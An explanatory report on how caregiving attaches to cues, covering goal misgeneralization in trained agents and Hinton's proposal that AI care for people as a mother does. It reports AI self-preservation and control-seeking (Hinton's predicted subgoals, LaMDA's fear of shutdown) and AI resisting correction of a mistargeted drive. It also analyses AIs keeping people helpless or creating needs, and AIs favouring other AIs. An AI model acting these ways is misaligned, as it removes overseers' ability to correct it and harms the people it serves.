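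Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, looked for the muscle that raises the inner eyebrow. They found it in five of six dogs, all but a Siberian husky. The four wolves they examined had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. In two-minute videos, dogs raised their inner eyebrows a median of ten times and wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that dogs' expressive eyebrows probably evolved because people preferred them.

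Wild relatives of the dog also have the muscle, which makes this less convincing. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* reports it in coyotes. *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* also found it fairly consistently in coyotes, and notes that earlier dissections had found it in some wolves. In *Beyond Domestication*, de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026) describe it in four wild South American species. People never bred coyotes for their faces, so the muscle may be an old one that wolves have largely lost rather than a new one that dogs gained. It may not have evolved for communication either, since *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* links the expression to where the dog is looking.

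People could still find the eyebrow movement appealing, whatever its origin. But the goldfish's mouth also drew care without having evolved to do so, and the eyebrow evidence doesn't yet show that dogs are more like cuckoos than goldfish. Cats might be a better example. Waller and colleagues mention research in which cats seeking care used a modified purr that seems to mimic a human infant's cry.

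### Virtual pets and robots

Machines can show signs of need without having any needs. The Tamagotchi, a toy released in Japan in 1996, was a plastic egg with a crude animal on a tiny screen. It beeped for food or attention, and the animal died if its owner neglected it. It had almost none of the features of the baby schema, but millions of children fed it. Such toys signal distress, and when the child responds, the beeping stops and the animal visibly thrives.

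In a 2013 study, the German social psychologist Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues showed 41 adults videos of a person treating a toy robot dinosaur called Pleo either affectionately or violently. The violent video caused more physical arousal and more negative feelings, and viewers expressed concern for the robot. Playing with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference, so the reaction did not depend on a bond with that toy.

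In a smaller study the following year, the group scanned people's brains while they watched someone treat a human, a robot or an inanimate object affectionately or violently. Affection toward the human and the robot produced similar patterns of activity. Violence produced a stronger response when the victim was human. In their review, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that abuse of robots and humans activates the brain in similar ways, but significantly more for humans.

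For their own experiment, Yang and colleagues showed 201 people a video of about 35 seconds in which someone abused one of three robots. One person broke the legs off a six-legged "spider", another kicked over a two-legged robot, and in the third video people hit and taunted a robot made by the company Unitree. The viewers reported these average levels of emotion:

| Robot | Anger | Guilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
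| Spider | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Unitree | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Viewers saw the spider as the least human of the three, and Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to how human the robots looked. But the videos also showed different kinds of abuse, such as taunting and the loss of a leg, which could also explain the differences. The paper also describes the Unitree robot inconsistently, as humanoid in the account of the method but as four-legged and animal-like in the discussion of viewers' comments.

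Those comments are more informative than the averages. Many people who watched the spider lose its legs said it couldn't feel anything, and some of them felt sorry for it anyway. "I did irrationally feel bad for it," one wrote. Others were angry mainly at the abuser, because they thought someone who bullies a robot might also bully people. That anger could protect a robot, but it isn't care for the robot, because it isn't directed at the robot's welfare.

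A cute robot might also get praise it hasn't earned. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. The robot's face was a screen showing either large eyes in the middle or small eyes higher up. People rated the big-eyed version cuter (4.0 versus 2.79 out of 5). They gave it 2.65 positive judgements for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the small-eyed version.

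With so few people, the difference in praise narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.061). It would matter if it held up, because some robots learn from people's praise. Eggers and colleagues describe earlier work in which 17% of people kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly. A program that gets too much praise can get stuck repeating useless actions that are rewarded. Misplaced care would then waste the person's kindness and also change how the robot behaves.

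### The engineer and the chatbot

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, decided that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. It had no face, body or voice, so he had only its text to judge by. LaMDA wrote that it was a person and that it was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine compared it to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. He tried to find it a lawyer, and when Google put him on leave he asked his colleagues to take good care of it. Google said that the evidence did not support his conclusion, and later dismissed him.

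Lemoine's care was a false positive if the intended target is human beings. Whether LaMDA could be harmed is a separate, disputed question, though most researchers who commented sided with Google. LaMDA was trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which people often express a fear of death, so it could produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Its plea is therefore very weak evidence of feeling. This doesn't prove that LaMDA felt nothing, and there is no agreed test that would.

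The case also shows that words can carry the cues of a child in need. Research on cuteness has begun to treat language as a source of such cues. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, a 2026 study, looks for the same effect in names, faces and AI avatars.

### When knowledge overrides the cue

Knowing what something is clearly limits care. People found teddy bears with infant features less attractive than grown dogs without them, and hardly anyone would save a doll before a child. Experience can also make the response to infant features more selective. In Archer and Monton's study, parents rated human infants as more attractive than non-parents did, but the two groups did not differ in their ratings of puppies, kittens or teddy bears.

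The strongest evidence comes from *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021). Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom asked children and adults whom to save in emergencies where only some of the victims could survive. Almost all the adults chose one human over as many as 100 dogs, while children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human. This suggests that people put humans first partly because they learn to as they grow up.

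These adults' choices don't necessarily contradict the responses of the students who felt more for a beaten dog than for a beaten man or woman. The students reported their feelings about a single victim, while the adults in the dilemmas chose between victims. A person could easily feel more for the dog and still save the human.

Knowledge has less effect on the feeling itself. The people who pitied the robot spider did so even though they did not believe it was in pain. Their disbelief might have kept them from acting on the pity, but they had no chance to.

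Knowing the facts gives a pet owner little reason to hold back care, because a dog really can be hungry or frightened. Knowledge might still lead owners to put people before pets, but that priority is not very firm. When Archer and Monton asked owners whether people were more important to them than their pet, average agreement was only about 3.3 on a five-point scale with 3 as the midpoint.

Charities use the same appeal. The World Wildlife Fund has a panda as its logo, and Faunalytics notes that animal advocates often feature young animals to attract more sympathy. A donor who responds to the panda isn't asked to choose between it and a less attractive species, or a child. Similarly, pet owners rarely have to weigh a vet's bill against what the money could do for a person, so even those who firmly believe that people come first seldom have to act on that belief.

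## How a learned goal can attach to the cue instead of the person

Pet owners rarely have to show whether they put people first, and neither would an AI system trained only on helpless humans, like the one in the first section. If it had learned to protect whatever looks helpless, that would be *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers first demonstrated this in simple video games unrelated to care.

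### The coin at the end of the level

Theorists had warned that a trained system might pursue a stand-in, or proxy, for its training objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They originally called the problem "objective robustness failure", but by the time the paper appeared at a conference in 2022, they had adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from a group at DeepMind.

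Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, an arcade game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

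The reward function was correct throughout, since only the coin ever earned points. But going right had earned just as many points in training, and it was apparently easier to learn. Three other experiments used mazes:

| What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese, always in the top right corner | the cheese could be anywhere | went to the top right corner |
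| A yellow diagonal line | the maze held a red line and a yellow gem | usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Opening chests, when keys were scarce | keys were plentiful | routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The yellow line case is the closest of these to the puzzle about care, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. The agent went by colour. In the third maze, keys opened chests, and the agent kept collecting keys even when it had no use for more. A protective system might similarly learn to stop a child's crying and keep doing so even when silence didn't help the child.

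Langosco and colleagues think agents learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it brings reward more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power can do better at the true objective by training on a proxy. Responding to a gaping mouth may be a good rule for a cardinal for the same reason.

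Varied training levels helped only when the goal's location varied too. Agents trained on thousands of different levels did not learn to pursue the coin, because it was at the right end of every level. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often. In the maze, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region, so a few exceptions won't always be enough.

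The agent's network also had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and the two learned different proxies. A system's choices and evaluations can therefore have different targets, much as a person may feel more for a beaten dog than for a human but still save the human.

To infer a goal from behaviour, Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

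Here *R* is a possible goal and *τ* is what the agent did. Suppose the two candidate goals are "protect humans" and "protect whatever looks helpless". Rescuing a crying infant is equally likely under both, so seeing the agent do it, even a thousand times, doesn't change the goals' relative odds. Seeing it ignore a crying doll or help a capable adult would change them.

### What later work added

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, the system must still be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation but behave in a way that fits some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything. The definition also excludes plain incompetence, so a robot that dropped every baby would not qualify.

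In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do it by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was losing points and could observe the losses. The expert had been a reliable cue in training, and the agent had not learned to drop the cue when it failed.

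In another game, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents that trained only on short games, when monsters were nearly always around, kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. The training data showed that apples were the goal, since the agents had earned points for apples and never for shields, but the distinction made too little difference to the score. Training on longer games, which included stretches without monsters, solved the problem.

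Shah and colleagues also found an example in a language model. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating sums such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The model treated asking a question as part of the task, as every sample had included one before the answer.

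*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. ACE, an agent intended as a remedy, got it in 65.42%. The paper's claim of a more than two-fold improvement is true only of the margin over the baseline, which rose from 3.6 percentage points to 9.9. ACE still failed to get the coin in about a third of levels. Tests of care need a baseline as well, because a system that ignores species altogether will sometimes help the human by chance.

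*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets an agent propose targets and adds an estimator that can reject bad ones. This is a little like the ewe, which is first interested in lambs in general, then uses her memory of one lamb's smell to reject the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites minimax regret, which trains an agent to shrink the largest gap between its score and the best possible score. A rare level with a misplaced coin hardly affects an average, but it can produce the largest gap. All three approaches still need an estimator, another model or a revealing training level to distinguish the right target from the wrong one.

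### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how a learner can prefer the cue. The example is constructed for this reference and does not describe a real system. A scorer decides how much care to give by adding two features, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\text{score} = w_1 h + w_2 c$$

The feature *h* ("human") has strength 1 when present, and the feature *c* ("looks helpless") has strength 3 because it is more conspicuous. In training the two always occur together, and the right score is always 1. Any weights *w*<sub>1</sub> on *h* and *w*<sub>2</sub> on *c* with *w*<sub>1</sub> + 3*w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 therefore give the right score throughout training, including 1 and 0, which use only *h*, and 0 and ⅓, which use only *c*.

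The usual training method leads to one of these solutions. It starts both weights at zero and changes each in proportion to the error and to the strength of its feature, so the second weight always moves three times as far as the first. With a step size of 0.05, the first update gives weights of 0.05 and 0.15 and a score of 0.5. The second gives 0.075 and 0.225 and a score of 0.75. The weights approach 0.1 and 0.3, which have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit.

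Adding one contrasting example, a non-human that looks helpless and should score 0, forces *w*<sub>2</sub> to be 0, so *w*<sub>1</sub> must be 1.

| Case | *h* | *c* | Score before the contrast | Score after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpless human | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Capable human | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Helpless-looking machine | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Machine with a doubled cue | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |

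Before the contrast, the scorer gives a capable human a score near zero and the machine almost as high a score as a helpless human. The doubled cue scores higher than any human in the table, much as the gull preferred the big green egg to its own. The cue is three times as strong as "human" but contributes nine times as much to the score, because its extra strength triples both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight counts.

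A contrasting example corrects the error only for the cue it varies. Suppose that the helpless humans also plead, with strength 2, and that the contrasting machine looks helpless but is silent. The smallest weights that fit these examples are 0.2 for "human", 0 for "looks helpless" and 0.4 for "pleads". A machine that pleads with strength 2 still scores 0.8, because the learned goal now relies on pleading instead of on looking helpless.

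Large models differ from this scorer in ways that could make the problem better or worse. They form their own features in many layers instead of being given one for "human", and those features can combine in ways that a sum can't express. A large model could therefore learn a contrasting example as an isolated exception and keep caring for every other pleading machine. It also doesn't start from zero, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about people, puppies and dolls. If earlier training had left the scorer with weights of 0.8 for "human" and 0 for the cue, training on the same helpless humans would have moved them only to 0.82 and 0.06, and a capable human would score 0.82. Whether a real model's starting point is that favourable has to be tested, and researchers have begun to do so by training models to care for one group and measuring how they treat others.

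### Proposals to train a caring drive

People on online AI safety forums had proposed copying parental care before Hinton suggested giving AI maternal instincts. The 2023 essay on recreating the caring drive calls attention to how a powerful animal comes to serve a weak one. Evolution built a mechanism that redirects a mother toward whatever gives the right signals around the time of birth, and it usually works because her baby is the one nearby. The essay suggested finding a training set-up that reliably produces something similar, then studying the result.

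Its rough plan was to put several artificial agents in a simulated world and first reward one of them for surviving. Later, a slower, weaker "baby" agent would appear beside it, and from then on the reward would depend only on how long the baby survived. If the first agent began to protect the baby in inventive ways, researchers would look inside it for the mechanism, remove or avoid any off switch, and change the target from the baby to people.

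The essay's author had no concrete blueprint and admitted that survival time is itself a proxy that a strong optimizer could exploit. The plan could also lead to the mistake that the coin agents made. The baby is always close by, small and slow, so an agent that learned to protect the small, slow thing nearby would earn full reward. However, the baby grows more capable while the reward still depends on it, which provides the missing contrasting example of a capable being that still deserves care. Training would also need decoys, such as small, slow things whose survival earns nothing.

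Replacing the target later might be harder than the plan suggests. The plan assumes that the agent stores the "baby" separately from the caring, in one place that someone can edit. Tinbergen's ducks had one response to a duckling's call and another to its pattern, with no general detector for "my young". An artificial agent could also lack a single representation of the target to replace.

A separate forum post offers a reason for optimism. Some birds won't feed a healthy chick if one cue is missing, and cuckoos can fool them, but human mothers seem harder to mislead. The post suggests this is because many things reward a mother: the sight, sound and smell of her child, its smile, and eventually hearing it say that everything is fine. Love for the child is the simplest idea that unites these rewards, so she learns to love the child. An AI rewarded separately for many aspects of human wellbeing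 might likewise learn to value wellbeing itself.

The toy scorer supports this argument on one condition. Let there be *n* different cues, each with strength 3. If all of them always accompany the human, the weight on "human" is 1/(1 + 9*n*), which falls from 0.1 with one cue to about 0.01 with nine. More cues make matters worse. But if each training example shows the human with only one of the cues, the weight is

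$$w_1 = \frac{n}{n+9}$$

and rises from 0.1 with one cue to 0.5 with nine. The human is then the only thing that the examples have in common. So the cues have to come apart in training, and the learner also needs some notion of the thing they share, which the toy simply supplies.

Even then, a fake that gave all nine cues at once would score 4.5. Reed warblers already combine sight and sound, yet a cuckoo chick makes up for having only one mouth by calling faster. Several cues protect a carer only if it checks whether they agree instead of just adding them up.

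### How Byrnes thinks sympathy finds its target

Steven Byrnes tries to explain how the human brain solves this problem. He is interested in a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that would learn much as the human brain does and whose programmers could choose its reward function. He is not describing language models, which have no brainstem that reacts to faces and get most of their knowledge of kindness from text.

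In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first posted in 2024, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that the genes largely specify. The second part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, issues rewards. Its difficulty is that everything a person knows about other people is in the first part, in a form that the genes could not have anticipated. No gene can refer to your friend Zoe. Byrnes proposes that sympathy for her arises in these steps:

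1. Inborn detectors respond to rough signs of another human, such as a face, a gait or a voice. They switch on a signal that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.
2. A learning circuit picks up which thoughts tend to accompany the flag. After that, merely thinking of Zoe can switch it on.
3. The flag briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. Whatever feeling the brain represents at that moment is then likely to be the one that Zoe seems to have.
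4. Another circuit, which learned to recognise pleasure and displeasure from one's own experience, reads that feeling. Because the flag is on, the brainstem treats it as hers.
5. If Zoe counts as a friend, her apparent pleasure produces reward and her apparent suffering produces the opposite. This is *Sympathy Reward*. If she counts as an enemy, the signs reverse.

Byrnes calls the second step generalization upstream of the reward signal, and it makes sympathy last. Without it, someone who closed their eyes to the spider in the first section's example would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine, because the punishment would stop. In Byrnes's account, just thinking about a spider, or about a friend in pain, triggers a real punishment signal, so the person doesn't unlearn the aversion.

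A rough formula, which simplifies his account, shows where the errors come from:

$$r = g \times f \times a \times v$$

Here *g* is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is how important the encounter feels, and *v* is how well the other seems to be doing. The false negatives that *Social drives 1* lists fit these terms: inattention or dehumanization sets *g* to 0, hostility reverses the sign of *f*, apparent unimportance lowers *a*, and hidden misery distorts *v*. A false positive occurs when a teddy bear switches on the flag, and no later step in the chain tests whether the bear can feel.

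People with the same circuit can also learn different goals from it. If the circuit usually fires when the other person is looking at you or talking to you, their pleasure at that moment tends to be about you, and you learn to want admiration, whereas you learn compassion if it often fires when they are busy with something else. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people want approval much more than they want others to be happy. As in the coin problem, two goals fit the same reward. An AI that encountered people only as users rating it would presumably be at risk of learning to want admiration.

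Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the learning circuit, fairly confident about the steps that involve attention, and much less confident about the friend-or-enemy circuit. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly toward them, but adds that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, because a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The theory is a detailed hypothesis with little direct evidence for its later steps.

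### Who belongs in the moral circle

In his 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what would go wrong if programmers gave a powerful AI something like Sympathy Reward. One of his main worries is the AI's "moral circle", the set of beings it cares about. The AI might leave people out (a false negative) and be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, or it might include teddy bears (a false positive) and spend resources on them that could have gone to humans.

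He thinks the inborn detectors reliably lead people to care about family members and not about bacteria. Concern for things in between varies by person and culture. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that admired friends do. People can also stop caring, especially when sympathy is unpleasant and they have an excuse to drop it. If an AI's concern could shift in the same way, a test on the day of release would not reveal where it would end up.

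In the ancient Near East, people fed and dressed statues of gods and took them to visit other statues. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, when the effect gradually faded. If he is right, experience with images removed these false positives without changing the inborn detectors. He wouldn't want an AI to care about the welfare of a photograph of a person, but he grants that this might be tricky to prevent.

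Programmers could build an AI's detectors with ordinary machine learning, since software can already recognise speech and faces. They could also make the detectors stricter than ours, which seem to respond to appealing animals. Byrnes leans toward stricter detectors, and his gut feeling is that the AI should care specifically about people and that animals would then be treated as well as people want them to be.

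He thinks people generally do want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. But it often does require one, as with the hens in the first section, and this is where Tse, Moret, Ziesche and Singer would object. His approach would also reproduce human indifference to any animal people don't care about. On the other hand, it makes the intended target clear, so errors are easier to identify. But a face or speech detector still detects cues, so it would miss a person who communicates only by typing and accept a convincing video of someone who doesn't exist.

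Sympathy Reward wouldn't be safe even if it were directed only at the right targets. An AI that wanted only to increase human pleasure might keep everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes would therefore combine it with "Approval Reward", a drive to be someone whom others would admire, which in people supports honesty and respect for others' wishes, but he doesn't know how to balance the two.

### Does empathy arise by default?

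Byrnes thinks that sympathy needs special machinery. Beren Millidge, another writer on AI and neuroscience, argued in 2023 that its core arises without such machinery, from the way mammals learn. A brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns to predict reward from its internal description of a situation. Its descriptions of "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" overlap, because keeping separate sets of concepts for itself and others would be wasteful. A brain that has learned to predict negative reward for the first will therefore predict somewhat negative reward for the second. On this view, empathy begins as a beneficial misgeneralization.

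Millidge predicts that empathy should come in degrees and be stronger toward beings that resemble the one who feels it. He cites research in which people's empathy for other species closely tracked how recently those species shared an ancestor with us. An AI that learned from human writing might describe itself much as it describes people, and so might come to care about them. Developers could measure how far this care extended by presenting the AI with different beings during training.

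In his 2024 reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that experience soon corrects a learned response that spreads to something similar. Tofu and feta look alike, but someone who likes tofu won't go on liking feta for that reason once they've tasted it. Similarly, a child who enjoys hugs might briefly feel good on seeing someone else hugged. Byrnes says this effect wouldn't last five minutes, let alone a lifetime, because no hug follows and the child stops expecting one.

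If the toy scorer learns that pain plus self is worth −1, with every feature at strength 1, it splits the weight equally between the two features. Pain plus someone else then scores −0.5, which is Millidge's spillover. If the scorer next learns that another's pain is worth 0, that score goes to 0, while its own pain stays at −1. The same kind of contrasting example that restored care for the capable human in the earlier case removes empathy in this one.

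Byrnes concedes that the overlap between the two descriptions persists, and his own theory uses it in the step where the brain reads Zoe's feelings. Millidge has suggested that the brain may add a real reward when the spillover occurs, depending on whether the other person is a friend. Their views are therefore close. They still disagree about whether learning alone would preserve empathy, and Byrnes has the better argument on that question, at least for a learner that keeps learning and whose own rewards don't depend on others.

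But people's rewards often depend on others. One reader of Byrnes's reply argued that being nice is rewarded in almost every setting, so the habit never gets corrected. Byrnes answered that people drop other childhood habits as soon as those stop being rewarded, and that teenagers are notorious for ignoring the feelings of the parents who still support them.

In a University of Southern California experiment described in Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad moments and saw their own winnings rise or fall after each one. Those who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, when they were no longer earning anything. Some gave up points to choose a gift it would like. So linking people's rewards to another's happiness can produce care that outlasts the reward, at least for the length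 of an experiment. The character was only a cartoon, though, and the result doesn't show that learning could create sympathy from nothing, because the participants already had ordinary human sympathy.

*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* takes a view close to Millidge's. People constantly simulate one another to get along, and the hypothesis is that this simulation already includes a weak drive to satisfy the other person. If so, making AI better at modelling people would also make it kinder. A reader of Byrnes's reply gave a counterexample from strategy games. After a sudden comeback, he pictures his opponent's dismay quite accurately, and it makes him smile.

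The correction Byrnes describes requires further learning, so any spillover of empathy that survived training would stay in an AI model with fixed weights. If Millidge is right that empathy follows resemblance to oneself, an AI system may empathise more with other AI systems than with people, because other AI systems could well be the beings most like it.

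## Hinton's proposal that AI should care for people as a mother does

Geoffrey Hinton brought the idea of copying parental care to a wide audience in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks developers should make AI care about people, and that people should not try to dominate something that will become much smarter than they are. The only example he could give of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby", as quoted in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025).

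He told Zhao (2025) that December that he had held this view for only a few months, but he has kept to it since. In May 2026 he argued in Toronto that technology leaders should stop treating superintelligent AI as an executive assistant and train it to be a mother, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. Boran (2026), a columnist who dislikes the metaphor, quotes his explanation that people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". In October he discussed the theme again at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, and in the Vienna Gödel Lecture. TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) announced the lecture with the question "Is AI Like us and will it like us?"

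Mothers show that one being can put a less capable being's needs ahead of its own. This supports Hinton's claim that such care is possible, but it doesn't explain how an AI would tell which beings to treat as its babies. At Ai4, he said it wasn't clear to him how to build the instinct, according to News-Press NOW. Asked three months later whether work on the idea had begun, he answered, "Not really," according to Balogh (2026) in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, which tries to begin that work. In November 2026, he still thought that far too little effort was going into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI, Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

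### Would the instinct last?

At Ai4, Hinton predicted that most superintelligent AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they wouldn't want people to die. Similarly, a parent might refuse a pill that would remove their love for their child, because they judge the pill by what they want now, which includes the child's survival.

By October 2026 he sounded less confident. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which summarises a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would persist even if the AI could change its own code. He didn't abandon the proposal, and told *The Telegraph* at the same festival that "we're toast" if developers fail to make AI care about us.

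The pill argument works only if the drive is active when the AI decides whether to change itself. Suppose an AI responded only to pleas, as Lorenz's hen responded only to a chick's call. If it rewrote its code when nobody was asking for help, it would have no particular reason to keep the part that responds to pleas. It might also lose the drive by accident, if it resolved conflicts between its goals without foreseeing the result.

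If the drive did last, any mistake in its target could last too. An AI that treated pleading programs as its babies would resist losing that concern, just as a parent would refuse a pill that removed their concern for their child. Hinton's AI mother is meant to be something people can't fire, unlike an assistant, so her care would need to have the right target before the AI became too powerful to correct.

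### What a baby has that an adult lacks

Hinton told Zhao that evolution put enormous effort into shaping maternal instincts, and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. At Ai4 he also mentioned the social pressure on mothers, according to ABC 17 News. Birth and bonding can matter too, as they do for the ewe that learns one lamb's smell. An adult facing an AI system supplies few of these things:

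| What ties a mother to her baby | What an adult offers an AI system |
| --- | --- |
| crying that she finds hard to bear | requests and complaints, often typed, which programs can imitate |
| an infant's face and body | an adult's face and body, if the system has a camera |
| hormonal changes around birth | nothing similar |
| months of close contact with one child | short exchanges, as one user among millions |
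| relatives and neighbours who would object to neglect | disapproval, which matters less as the system gains power |

Fathers and adoptive parents care for children they didn't give birth to, so care doesn't require everything in the left-hand column. But they still spend years with a particular child, and other people can step in if they fail.

A baby's control over its mother is also narrow. It can get her to feed it and pick it up, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets an injection. Hinton seems to accept something similar about AI. In September 2026 he said that even a "very benevolent" superintelligent AI would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). People might be safe with such an AI without controlling it.

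Other animals besides human babies get a more capable animal to serve them. Cuckoo chicks do this to reed warblers, and cats arguably do it to people. These examples strengthen Hinton's case that the weak can direct the strong, but they also show that an outsider can benefit from the same parental responses.

### Which cue would mark people out?

*¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), an EFE story from Tenerife published in Paraguay by ABC Color, opens with the idea of a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. If the cue is helplessness compared with the carer, a superintelligent AI would have no reason to ignore capable adults, which solves one problem from the four cases at the start of this report. A healthy adult at work isn't helpless compared with other people, but would be compared with the AI.

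But almost everything else would look helpless too. Suppose we could measure capability on a single scale, with an adult human at 10 and a dog at 1. An AI at 20 is ahead of the human by 10 points and of the dog by 19, so the human looks about half as helpless as the dog. An AI at 1,000 is ahead by 990 and 999, so the dog looks only slightly more helpless than the human. Any older or smaller AI model would also look helpless.

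Other cues have gaps too, as do the face and speech detectors that Byrnes considers. Fluent language used to be unique to people, but chatbots now have it too. A system that cared for whoever gives it instructions would leave out people who never use it and include other programs that do.

Large AI models may not need a simple cue, because they have learned from text what a human being is. They could apply that category to people they have never encountered, much as the adults in the rescue dilemmas put human strangers first. However, knowing who is human doesn't make an AI care about humans in particular, so Byrnes's worry about the moral circle remains even for an AI that understands people perfectly. In a similar example about understanding what people want, Hinton told *The Atlantic* that a moderately intelligent AI that had to reduce carbon dioxide might get rid of people, whereas a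 really smart one would realise that they wanted a better world to live in. He added that at present AI systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have been given, not to protect our well-being.

### Biology, and what mothers are really like

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the biology of care. A machine without hormones could still act for people's welfare, but biology has specific functions in mammals, such as preparing a ewe to bond with her lamb. If an AI's care depended on any of these functions, something else would have to perform them. The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt that a machine would care reliably and for the right targets than to doubt that it could care at all.

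Real mothers are also less devoted than the metaphor suggests. They get tired, have other children and want lives of their own. In many species maternal care ends after weeks or months. Some human mothers keep directing their grown children's lives and call it concern. An engineer wouldn't have to copy the tiredness, but an AI that never stopped trying to keep someone safe could be even more controlling than a human mother, and might never let them take a risk.

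Boran calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine, and prefers governance and accountability. Hinton could replace "maternal" with "parental" and keep his argument. He also supports regulation, and told *The Atlantic* that independent evaluators should test AI models. Accountability is harder to reconcile with his proposal, because nobody could remove an AI that held the role of mother.

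### A reason to keep people helpless

If an AI's care depended on helplessness, it might have a reason to keep people helpless. Suppose it multiplied each person's wellbeing by their helplessness and tried to maximize the total. A person with a helplessness of 1 and a wellbeing of 5 would add 5 to the total. If the AI taught this person to manage alone, their wellbeing might rise to 8 while their helplessness fell to 0.2, so they would add only 1.6 despite being better off.

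Rewarding each act of help doesn't solve this. In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) tells how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar every time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began force-feeding the boy water to earn more. An AI that maximized the number of needs it met could similarly create needs to meet them.

Christian does not discuss helplessness cues, but his account of care explains what is wrong in both cases. He argues that true care must include helping people to care for one another and to stop needing care. His counterexample is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine feeds, houses and medicates people who live alone in small rooms. The machine makes the population fit its care by destroying infants who seem likely to grow too strong to be happy with the life it provides.

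An AI could avoid this incentive by using helplessness to decide what help someone needs, but not how much they matter. A paralysed person and an athlete would then count equally but get different help. In the rough model of the four cases, this means putting the weight on being human and none on looking helpless.

Care sometimes means refusing a request, which makes the parental analogy harder to apply to adults. Christian points out that an AI that adopted a compulsive gambler's apparent goals would help them gamble. He suggests several reasons a carer might refuse, including what the person's future self would want. A parent can often appeal to the adult the child will become, who may be grateful for having had less candy. An adult won't grow up into the AI's equal, so the AI would need some other justification for overruling them.

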